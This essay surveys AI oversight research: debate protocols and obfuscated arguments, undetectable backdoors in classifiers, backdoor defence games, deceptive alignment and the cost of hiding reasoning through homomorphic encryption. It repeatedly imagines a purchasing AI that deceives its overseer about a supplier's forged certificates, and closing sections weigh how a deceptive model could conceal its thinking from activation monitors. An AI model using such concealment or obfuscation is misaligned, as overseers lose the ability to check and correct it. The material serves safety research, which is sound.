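An overseer who examines a single decision thoroughly may still find its justification too long to check. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate to address this problem. One AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides. The attacker picks a doubtful step, the defender breaks it into smaller steps, and they continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. A debate about whether Supplier X is safe might end with the judge checking whether the laboratory named on a certificate exists.

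This takes very little of the judge's time if the attacker can find the error. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a defender who writes out a computation made of $s$ simple logic gates and an all-powerful attacker who points to a gate with the wrong output. The judge needs to read only $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, of which $\log_2 s$ identify the gate and three give its output and two inputs. That is about 23 bits for a million gates and about 43 for a trillion.

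Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), described what happens when the attacker cannot find the error. They had tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is to blame. They called this the obfuscated argument problem. (Cryptographic obfuscation, which disguises how a program works, is a separate subject.)

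A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. To argue that it has no prime factors, a dishonest debater chooses a number $X$ and claims that no prime factor is smaller than $X$ and that none is larger. At least one of these claims must be false. But an honest debater who could always tell which one to attack could use that ability to factor the number, which nobody is known to have done.

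Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, and one flaw in an unknown place. A judge who checks one step at random has a one in a thousand chance of finding the flaw, and must check 950 steps for a 95 percent chance. Asked about any particular step, the honest debater can only say that it is 99.9 percent likely to be right, and a dishonest critic of a sound argument can say the same. In both cases the judge hears that there is an error somewhere, and the steps the judge checks are almost always fine.

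The debater's figures for individual steps do not determine how likely the whole argument is to be right. If each of 1,000 steps has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, the chance that they are all right could be anything from 0 to 99.9 percent. It is 0 if there is always exactly one wrong step, about 37 percent if the errors are independent, and 99.9 percent if the errors all occur together. The judge also makes mistakes, and a judge who wrongly faults 1 percent of sound steps will find about ten "flaws" in a perfect 1,000-step argument. Barnes and Christiano found that the honest side often needed the judge to be at least 99 percent confident about a single step, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

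In an obfuscated argument, the speaker may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the faulty step. Suppose the purchasing system gives a 1,000-step argument that Supplier X's parts are safe. If the system lies at step 612 by stating that the certificates are genuine, a second copy of the system, acting as critic, could point to that step. But if the argument rests on hundreds of inferences about materials and loads, both copies could know from the delivery records that the parts are unsafe and still be unable to tell which inference fails. Even an overseer with epistemic dominance, who knew everything the system knows, would learn only that the conclusion is false.

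An overseer could reject long arguments of this kind, but honest arguments are often long too, and often depend on every step. Experts reach many conclusions using concepts and experience that a layperson lacks, so convincing a layperson takes a different and much longer argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can judge may be too long for an AI system to write out, even when the system's own computation is short. Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. They believed that neither kind of argument exists for many important decisions.

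### Making the prover find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to solve the problem by changing which side has to locate the error. The prover defends an answer, and its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be right. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability for the answer.
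2. The prover breaks its claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be wrong together.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats from step 2.
5. After $d$ rounds, a human judge decides whether the claim they have reached is true.

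The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the direction of the error correctly, and loses points if it named the wrong direction. More points are at stake each round. The truth isn't known before the last round, so the scoring until then compares the estimator's latest probabilities with its previous ones, which penalises inconsistent estimates.

Suppose the prover presents the flawed 1,000-step argument as three rounds of ten subclaims. In the first round, the estimator gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance, assuming exactly one is wrong. The prover does not know which one either. If it picks a subclaim and says 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. By the last round the probabilities are around 99.9 percent, and the prover still cannot gain on average. In an ordinary debate the critic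 would lose because it could not find the flaw, but here the prover cannot win because it does not know where the flaw is.

The **stability condition** gives an honest prover some protection against a dishonest estimator. Suppose each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being changed from the truth. The breakdown is $\rho$-stable if these changes alter the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, for every $\epsilon$ and however the changes are correlated. For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the result, so $\rho$ is 4. A 1 percent chance of error in each study then gives at most a 4 percent chance of error in the conclusion.

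For the argument that needs all 1,000 steps, $\rho$ is 1,000, and a 0.1 percent chance of error in each step could mean that the conclusion is certainly wrong. Even if the argument is sound, a dishonest estimator could therefore assign the conclusion a probability of zero and each step a probability of 99.9 percent. The prover could then show only that some step's probability should be 0.1 percentage points higher.

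Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee for each side. A prover that knows the correct answer to every subclaim, and has a $\rho$-stable breakdown, can secure an average score of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, however much computation the estimator uses. Against any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits its average score to

$$\frac{P}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $P$ is the proportion of questions the prover answers correctly and $\eta$ is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, an honest prover averages at least 1/256, and one that answers half the questions wrongly averages at most 1/512 plus $\eta$. Only the honest prover's guarantee requires stability. If a breakdown is unstable, the overseer may reject a true claim, but a prover still gains nothing on average by lying.

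The estimator that achieves this has a size proportional to $q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2$, where $n$ is the length of the question in bits, and it can use the prover's abilities at every step. Its size grows slowly with the length of the question but exponentially with the number of subclaims. Each extra subclaim per round makes the estimator more than eight times as large, and with ten subclaims the term $2^{3q}$ is about a billion. Halving $\eta$ makes the estimator four times as large, and $\eta$ has to be small compared with 1/256 for the scores to distinguish honest provers from dishonest ones. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs the estimator using the true answers, so in practice training would have to find the estimator some other way.

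### Arguments that fail the condition

The protocol fails most clearly on mathematical proofs, because one wrong step invalidates a proof. It also fails on close votes. If 50 of 99 studies support a drug, a single bad study reverses the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would help with a long proof, but there is no such checker for a long chain of judgements about a supplier.

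Barnes was impressed by the technical work in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Irving agreed in the comments. Barnes added that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. Irving also acknowledged that the estimator has to know what the prover knows. A much stronger prover could use arguments the estimator could not counter, and the overseer would again face Christiano's problem of matching the knowledge of the process being examined.

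The definition of stability above is a corrected version from July 2026. The 2025 definition made the paper's main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined the paper, found and fixed the error.

### Refinements and tests in 2026

In October the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The prover states an answer to every subclaim. The opponent can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues from that subclaim.

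If a prover falsely claims that two thirds of the studies support a drug, at least a quarter of the studies it lists as supportive don't support it. Picking a listed study at random therefore exposes a lie at least a quarter of the time. If at least $1/\rho$ of the listed items are false in each of $d$ rounds, the chance of following a lie through every round is at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho = 4$ and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions catch a false claim 95 percent of the time. Checking everything would take 970,299 judgements if there were 99 studies or subclaims at every level. This guarantee holds for each question separately, while the 2025 result holds on average.

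Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can access human judgement only by asking people questions, because any such protocol needs on the order of $\rho^d$ judgements. For an argument that needs all 1,000 steps, this is about 1,000 judgements, whether the prover presents it as one round of 1,000 subclaims or three rounds of ten.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reaches a similar limit with a single prover and no opponent. If a result would survive errors in 1 percent of the human judgements behind it, a verifier needs to check only on the order of 100 of them, however many there are, but it has to check them all if the result depends on every one. There is an exception when the source of answers has a particular algebraic structure. A database can have this structure, but there is no reason to think that human judgement does.

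Experiments have not yet shown whether the theory works in training. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models as prover and estimator on questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims drifted from the original claim. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives the theory describes and what reinforcement learning teaches a model, and do not regard the result as a refutation of the theory. They say the small size of their models is not the whole explanation, but their largest model had only 8 billion weights, and they never tested obfuscated arguments. The result is better evidence that the protocol is hard to train than that its incentives are wrong.

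Other forms of debate have done better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate made models less likely to earn high scores without doing the task properly, but it left tasks without an automatic check to future work. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people benefit from judging debates in a way that weaker AI judges do not. If that holds generally, an overseer cannot save much human time by handing the judging to a weaker model.

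### How large the hider's advantage is

In the 1,000-step case, the dishonest prover writes one argument of ordinary length, so its overhead is close to 1, while the overseer has to make about 1,000 checks. The gap widens when the prover does not have to write the whole argument. In a debate with ten rounds of ten subclaims, the prover writes only 100 subclaims, but the full argument has 10 billion final steps. If every step matters, the overseer needs on the order of 10 billion judgements. If each round is stable with $\rho = 4$, the overseer still needs about a million.

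The advantage is smaller than these figures suggest when the overseer can refuse. A manufacturer can decline to buy from any supplier whose safety rests on a fragile argument, so obfuscation won't get Supplier X the contract, though the manufacturer will also turn away some honest suppliers. Refusing is much harder for an overseer monitoring a million episodes a day, because stopping every episode it cannot fully check would mean shutting the system down.

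The overseer may also do better to examine the prover's activations instead of the argument. The prover of an obfuscated argument cannot locate the flaw, but it has the information that the conclusion is false. A probe that could read that information from the activations would take far less computation than 1,000 checks of the argument, provided that the prover could not hide it from the probe as well.

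## What cryptography proves about inspection

A probe can read a fact from a model's activations only if the computation leaves it there in a readable form. Cryptographers have spent decades designing computations that keep facts unreadable, and some of their methods carry over to machine learning. The resulting theorems limit every possible inspection tool if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Most of the theorems concern backdoors and their secret triggers.

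### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Suppose the manufacturer buys a classifier that reads a supplier's file and approves or rejects the supplier. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether the buyer could tell if a dishonest seller had planted a backdoor. They define a backdoor as having a secret key that lets its holder get either verdict on any file by changing the file slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient test is one that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

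Their most general theorem is about a buyer who can only submit files and read verdicts. A dishonest seller can add a backdoor to any classifier so that a buyer without the key cannot efficiently find even one file on which the original and the tampered version differ. Accuracy tests don't help because both versions get the same score. Even a buyer who has seen some files altered to trigger the backdoor cannot make a new one. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. They exist if one-way functions do, so this is among the weakest assumptions used in cryptography.

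Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for two simple kinds of model, having all the weights does not help a buyer detect tampering. The seller runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. No efficient test can show whether the seller tampered, even if the buyer has the weights, the data and those random numbers.

One of these models uses random Fourier features, a method that passes the data through a layer of randomly chosen waves and trains only a weighted sum of the results. Its proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, the problem of finding a hidden direction in a cloud of random points from noisy measurements, is hard. This problem is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The other model is a network with a single hidden layer of random units.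 Its proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few of many noisy variables. This is hard if the planted clique problem is hard, where the task is to find a group of mutual acquaintances secretly added to a random social network.

Both models are far simpler than a language model, and their random layers are untrained, so the theorems about weights do not directly apply to deployed systems. But they show that complete access to a model's weights is not enough in general to rule out a backdoor. They also undermine one kind of safety certificate, because a classifier can be indistinguishable from one that no small change to the input would fool, even though every input has a small change that fools it.

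### A game with a random trigger

An overseer who is monitoring a running system has an easier task than a buyer inspecting a model in advance. The overseer can wait for each input to arrive and decide only whether that input is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this task as a game. It uses a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that answer 0 or 1:

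1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$ but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ and an ordinary random input, or $f^*$ and $x^*$. The defender sees a full description of the function and must say which case it is.

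The defender can win only because the trigger is random. In the class of functions that answer 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, an attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an $f$ that answers 1 on the trigger and an $f^*$ that answers 1 on a different input. Whichever function the defender received, it would almost always answer 0 on the input given with it, so the defender could only guess.

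For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "reject any supplier whose average delay exceeds $t$ days" have a VC dimension of 1. A suitable $t$ can accept or reject any one supplier, but no $t$ rejects the more punctual of two suppliers and accepts the other. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

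$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a billion, the defender loses roughly one game in a million. If the VC dimension is a trillion, as it could be for very large neural networks, the same backdoor can reduce the defender to guessing.

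The defender relearns the function from a sample of its answers, small enough that it probably contains no altered ones. If the relearned function disagrees with the given one on the suspicious input, that is evidence of a backdoor. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. The version that achieves the bound above takes exponential time, but the method is efficient for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. In a model of computation where programs can consult a random function, Christiano and colleagues also found a class that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently.

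Decision trees show how a defender can do better than relearning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose that $f$ asks $j$ questions about the trigger and $f^*$ asks $k$. The two trees disagree on every input that would get the same replies to all these questions, and at least a fraction $2^{-(j+k)}$ of uniformly random inputs would. A backdoor that changes at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of answers therefore needs

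$$j + k \geq \log_2(1/\varepsilon).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-60}$, one of the trees must have a path of at least 30 questions. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of following a path that long. The attacker chose $f$ before the trigger was picked at random, so the long path is almost certainly in $f^*$. The defender can reject any input that takes 30 or more questions, which requires no more computation than running the tree once.

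Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it depends on how the function reached its answer. It is the closest the theory comes to a monitor that reads activations. An example by Thomas Read shows why the defence may be hard to extend. He found a logical formula with a backdoor in which no gate receives an unusual pattern of inputs, even on the trigger input. The defender would have to rewrite the formula to find anything unusual.

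### Programs that nobody can read

Decision trees are a limited class, but Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, can carry out any computation. Christiano and colleagues proved that for polynomial-size circuits, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exist.

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. An indistinguishability obfuscator guarantees that if two programs are the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can distinguish their rewritten versions. Suppose one purchasing program approves Supplier X after calculating that the certificates are forged and that nobody will check. Another program of the same size always makes the same decisions through an innocent calculation. If one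 of them were obfuscated this way, an overseer with the full text of the result could not efficiently determine which program it came from.

With unlimited time, such an obfuscator would be easy to build. It could go through all programs in order of length and output the first one with the right behaviour, so it would turn both originals into the same program. Building an efficient one is much harder. Researchers defined the idea in 2001, and Jain, Lin and Sahai built an efficient obfuscator from well-studied assumptions in 2021. "Efficient" here means only that the number of steps is polynomial, so a method that takes $n^{10}$ steps qualifies, even though that is $10^{30}$ steps for $n = 1{,}000$.

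The guarantee covers only programs that behave identically, but a backdoor changes the program's output on the trigger. The proof therefore uses functions whose outputs look random to anyone without a key, so the defender cannot work out what the output on the trigger would have been without the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a construction like this. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in the informal sense of being hard to reverse-engineer.

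### What 2026 did to the assumptions

All these impossibility results depend on problems being hard, and in late 2026 AI systems solved some problems faster than researchers had thought possible. The best known is 3-SAT, which asks whether $n$ true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions involving three variables each. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm for it needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some constant $c > 0$. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its algorithm handles $n$ variables and $m$ conditions in a number of steps that is polynomial in $n+m$, multiplied by

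$$2^{O\left(n\,(\log n)^{-1/2}\,\log\log n\right)}.$$

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. The notation $2^{o(n)}$ means the exponent grows more slowly than $n$.

The new algorithm's exponent grows only slightly more slowly than the number of variables, $n$. If we set the hidden constant to 1 and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent for a problem with $2^{64}$ variables is $0.75n$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{19}$. Cryptographers usually assume much less than the Exponential Time Hypothesis did. Often they assume only that no attack takes polynomial time. For obfuscation, they typically assume that attacks take at least $2^{n^{\varepsilon}}$ steps for some small $\varepsilon$ (a different quantity from the attacker's $\varepsilon$ above). With $\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and the same $n$, that exponent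 is about 4.3 billion. The new algorithm is too slow to contradict either assumption.

Attacking a cipher through 3-SAT also requires translating it into a formula, which adds variables. Trying every 256-bit key takes $2^{256}$ attempts, so if the formula had 100,000 variables, the new algorithm would be faster only if its exponent were below 0.26 percent of $n$. Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for several other famous problems, because translating them adds too many variables. A subexponential algorithm for every problem in NP (the problems whose solutions are easy to check) would require solving 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{o(1)}}$, and the new result is far from that. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an ordinary exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000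 digits.

The refutation did weaken some stronger assumptions. kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* that researchers in Bochum soon published a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, the problem behind many digital signatures. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to derive similar attacks on some lattice problems, but these would beat existing attacks only on astronomically large inputs.

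Anthropic's lattice results in November were a separate advance. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a quantum algorithm for module lattices, whose repeating algebraic structure makes cryptosystems faster. For a fixed number of structured components, each of size $n$, the algorithm takes about $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps. If it took exactly $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps, doubling $n$ from 1,024 to 2,048 would raise the number of steps from $2^{100}$ to $2^{121}$, whereas an algorithm that took $2^n$ steps would go from $2^{1024}$ to $2^{2048}$.

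The computation actually required is far greater at present. The Group estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the American standards. Ryan (2026) likewise concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. Anthropic found no faster attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on them. But the Group expects the attack on structured lattices to improve.

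Continuous learning with errors, the assumption behind the backdoor in random Fourier features, has none of this algebraic structure. In September, Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from \(n+o(n)\) Samples*, gave an algorithm for some versions of the related unstructured problem, learning with errors. It takes $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$ steps, which is again far more than $2^{n^\varepsilon}$ for large $n$. The results affect the theorems as follows:

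| Theorem | Assumption | Effect of the 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier can contain a backdoor that queries cannot find | Secure digital signatures | Some elliptic-curve and structured-lattice schemes lost theoretical security, but any secure scheme is enough |
| A random Fourier feature model can hide a backdoor in its weights | Continuous learning with errors | No polynomial-time attack |
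| A random single-layer network can hide a backdoor in its weights | Planted clique | No polynomial-time attack |
| No efficient defence exists for circuits | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | Assumptions of $2^{n^\varepsilon}$ hardness survive the 3-SAT algorithm |

The 2021 obfuscator relies partly on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break even without the new attack, so it was never secure against quantum computers. If one of these assumptions failed, that would remove a proof that no efficient inspection tool can exist, but it would not automatically give an overseer a usable one.

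### Explanations that exist but may be out of reach

A more hopeful view of inspection draws on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11 percent of the digits of $\pi$ were 3s, instead of 10 percent, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. A trained network is surprising in a similar way, because it makes far fewer errors than a random one. People who take this view hope that any such regularity has an explanation that a computer can check efficiently once somebody supplies it.

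The computational no-coincidence conjecture, from the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, makes this precise for reversible circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that takes $3n$ bits and returns $3n$ bits. Let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, which receives $C$ and a string of advice $\pi$, such that:

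- for every $C$ with property $P(C)$, there is a $\pi$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ for which $V(C, \pi) = 1$;
- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits $C$, no such $\pi$ exists.

A circuit that behaved randomly would have property $P$ only by a very unlikely coincidence. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs ending in $n$ zeros, and each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of producing an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. The probability that none of them does is therefore about $e^{-2^n}$. With $n = 10$, we would expect 1,024 such inputs, and the chance of finding none is less than one in $10^{444}$. But a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the final zeros into ones. The advice $\pi$ is supposed to contain a reason like this.

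If the second condition covered all circuits that lack the property, instead of 99 percent of random ones, $V$ would be checking proofs, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. The weaker condition allows $V$ to accept some circuits that lack the property, so $\pi$ is closer to strong evidence than to a proof. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

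The Center wants to give these explanations to software and does not expect people to understand them. The software would, for instance, flag an answer that a model reached by an unusual mechanism. If the conjecture is false for a reason related to explanations, the Center says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that the advice exists. The prime factors of RSA-2048 also exist, but knowing that doesn't help anyone find them. The conjecture is therefore compatible with the theorem about circuits. Each backdoored circuit in that proof has a short explanation, the attacker's key, and Christiano and colleagues note that a defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger. The defender loses because finding the explanation is infeasible. An overseer would need to get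 the explanation from whatever produced the circuit, or build it up during training, while the structure is still forming.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An overseer who cannot find a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

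They start from an old way of correcting unreliable programs. For example, a program might add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by $n$, but give wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To find $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$, asks the program for $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then asks it to add the two results. Since $u$ cancels out, the answer is $x + y$ if the program was right all three times, which happens about 61 percent of the time. With 101 different choices of $u$, the most common answer is right at least 99 percent of the time, though the user never finds out which inputs cause errors.

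The same method can work on a classifier. If a supplier's true risk is nearly a linear function of the figures in its file, the manufacturer can calculate Supplier X's risk from the model's scores for related random files. Each of those files looks typical on its own, so a trigger in the real file has no influence. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved guarantees for cases where the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a family of logical functions that includes shallow decision trees. The guarantees rely only on properties of the model that a buyer can check, such as its accuracy, and the method doesn't use the model's weights. Just adding noise to the real file can fail, because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for every file near it.

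The main limitation is the assumption that the true answers are close to a low-degree polynomial, which is unlikely to hold for good purchasing decisions or good answers to questions in English. The cleaned model's answers are also accurate only on average, so they may still be wrong about Supplier X. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their work as preliminary evidence that such methods could become practical.

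### Training has no key

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors because of their resemblance to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly when those signs are missing. A backdoor's trigger corresponds to an input that reveals to the model that training is over. But the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that the strength of this analogy limits what the theorems show about deceptive alignment.

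The impossibility theorems assume a designer who builds the model around a secret, and ordinary training has no such designer. A developer who trains a model has the data, can keep intermediate versions and can choose the random numbers. Choosing the random numbers would be enough to prevent the tampering in the random Fourier feature result. Christiano and colleagues think access to the whole training process might reveal a trigger even in an obfuscated model.

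A theorem from October 2026 supports the idea that secrets of this kind are hard to produce by training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. Training on those labels produces a model that recognises the trigger, so the training procedure can learn the trigger rule. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it.

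Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's and the defender's success rates rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

The result is about attackers who poison data, but the reasoning seems to extend to ordinary training, which can only produce rules that training can learn. However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and an overseer worried about deceptive alignment may have none, since the model has behaved well on every input so far. Relearning the model from its own answers might not help either because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, a similar learning process is supposed to have produced the deception. The defender has a chance in their game because the trigger is random, and there is no reason for a real trigger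 to be random. They expect mechanistic defences to transfer better, because a tool that could detect how a model concludes that it is in training would not depend on how the trigger arose.

A capable AI system could also act as a designer. If the purchasing system wrote a separate program to rank bids, it could in principle choose a key and obfuscate the program, and the theorems would then apply to that program. The manufacturer could refuse to run any program it cannot read, a rule that is much easier to enforce for new software than for a model already in use.

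Hidden reasoning also has to do more than a backdoor does. In the game, $f^*$ must match $f$ on almost every input, so the hidden part can be a small test that does nothing until the trigger appears. Checking a digital signature takes a tiny fraction of the computation that a large model needs for one answer, so the overhead factor $k$ is close to 1. But the purchasing system's knowledge of the forgeries affects award after award, so the system has to compare new delivery records with old ones, revise its estimates and use them in its next decision. To hide this from an overseer who can read every activation, the system would have to keep each intermediate result unreadable and still compute with it. Cryptography can do that in principle, but it requires extra computation whenever the system runs, which the backdoor theorems do not measure.

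## The price of computing in encrypted form

Homomorphic encryption is the best-developed way to compute on data that stays unreadable. The data's owner encrypts it, a machine without the key computes on the encrypted version, and the owner decrypts the answer, which is the same one the machine would have got from the original data. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) presents it as a way for an untrusted server to run a language model on a customer's question without learning the question. If a model ran part of its own reasoning this way, an overseer who read the activations would see only encrypted numbers for that part.

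### Calculating with unreadable numbers

A toy scheme, far too small to be secure, shows how this is possible. The secret key is an odd number, here 1,001. To encrypt a bit $m$, which is 0 or 1, the owner picks a small random number $r$ and a larger one $q$ and computes

$$c = m + 2r + 1001q.$$

The owner decrypts $c$ by dividing it by 1,001 and checking the remainder, which is odd if $m$ was 1 and even if $m$ was 0. Suppose the owner encrypts 1 twice and gets 52,059, with a remainder of 7, and 38,047, with a remainder of 9. A machine without the key can still multiply and add these numbers. The product has a remainder of 7 × 9 = 63, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1, the right answer for 1 × 1. The sum has a remainder of 16, which is even, so it decrypts to 0, which is 1 + 1 without the carry. These two operations on bits are enough to build any computation.

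But the remainders grow. If the machine multiplies the product by itself, 63 × 63 = 3,969 is larger than the key, so the remainder becomes 966 and the answer decrypts to 0 instead of 1. Real schemes use different mathematics and much larger numbers, but errors build up in them too. Bootstrapping solves this by having the machine run the decryption procedure on a value that is still encrypted, using an encrypted copy of the key. This gives a fresh encryption of the same value with a small error. *updates on heir homomorphic encryption* (Kun, 2026) reports that bootstrapping is the slowest part of the method. Kun works on HEIR, a Google compiler that converts ordinary programs into encrypted ones.

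Encrypted values also take up far more space than the originals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rosemary* (2026) that leading systems spend 71 to 85 percent of their running time moving data between storage and processors. Accuracy suffers much less. In *Cerium* (2025), an encrypted image classifier was right 91.4 percent of the time, the same as the unencrypted version. A hidden computation could therefore give results as good as an open one, and its disadvantage would be almost entirely the extra computing resources it needs.

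### No shortcuts

An ordinary program checks a condition and skips the work it doesn't need. A program running on encrypted data can't read the result of that check, so it has to do the work for every possible outcome, then combine the results to keep only the right one. An encrypted computation therefore always takes as long as its worst case. *SoK* (Guan, 2026) surveys more than 125 works on encrypted computing and concludes that being unable to read their data makes programs behave intrinsically differently.

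Suppose the purchasing system runs a one-step check on every supplier and a 1,000-step analysis on the 2 percent that look suspicious. Without encryption, that averages 21 steps per supplier. With encryption, every supplier takes 1,001 steps, about 48 times as many, before counting the extra computation each encrypted step requires.

Encryption wastes less computation in a single run of a language model, which does nearly the same arithmetic whatever the input. It wastes more in search and planning, where an unencrypted program could stop as soon as it found a good answer. An overseer would probably worry most about hidden planning, which is also where encryption is most wasteful.

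### The case that encryption is too expensive

In 2022 a participant in an alignment research programme reviewed the cryptographic literature to see whether a deceptive model could use published methods to conceal its thinking. The review was an appendix to an essay on the speed prior, a preference during training for models that use less computation. The author assumed that the model would already know every published technique, and considered three places a usable one might come from:

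- If the technique is public, its cost is known, and the overseer can ask whether the model could afford it.
- If it exists only in confidential or classified work, the model would have to break into somebody's systems to get it, which carries a high risk of detection.
- If nobody has invented it, the model would have to do the research itself, and inspection tools might notice a model thinking about cryptography.

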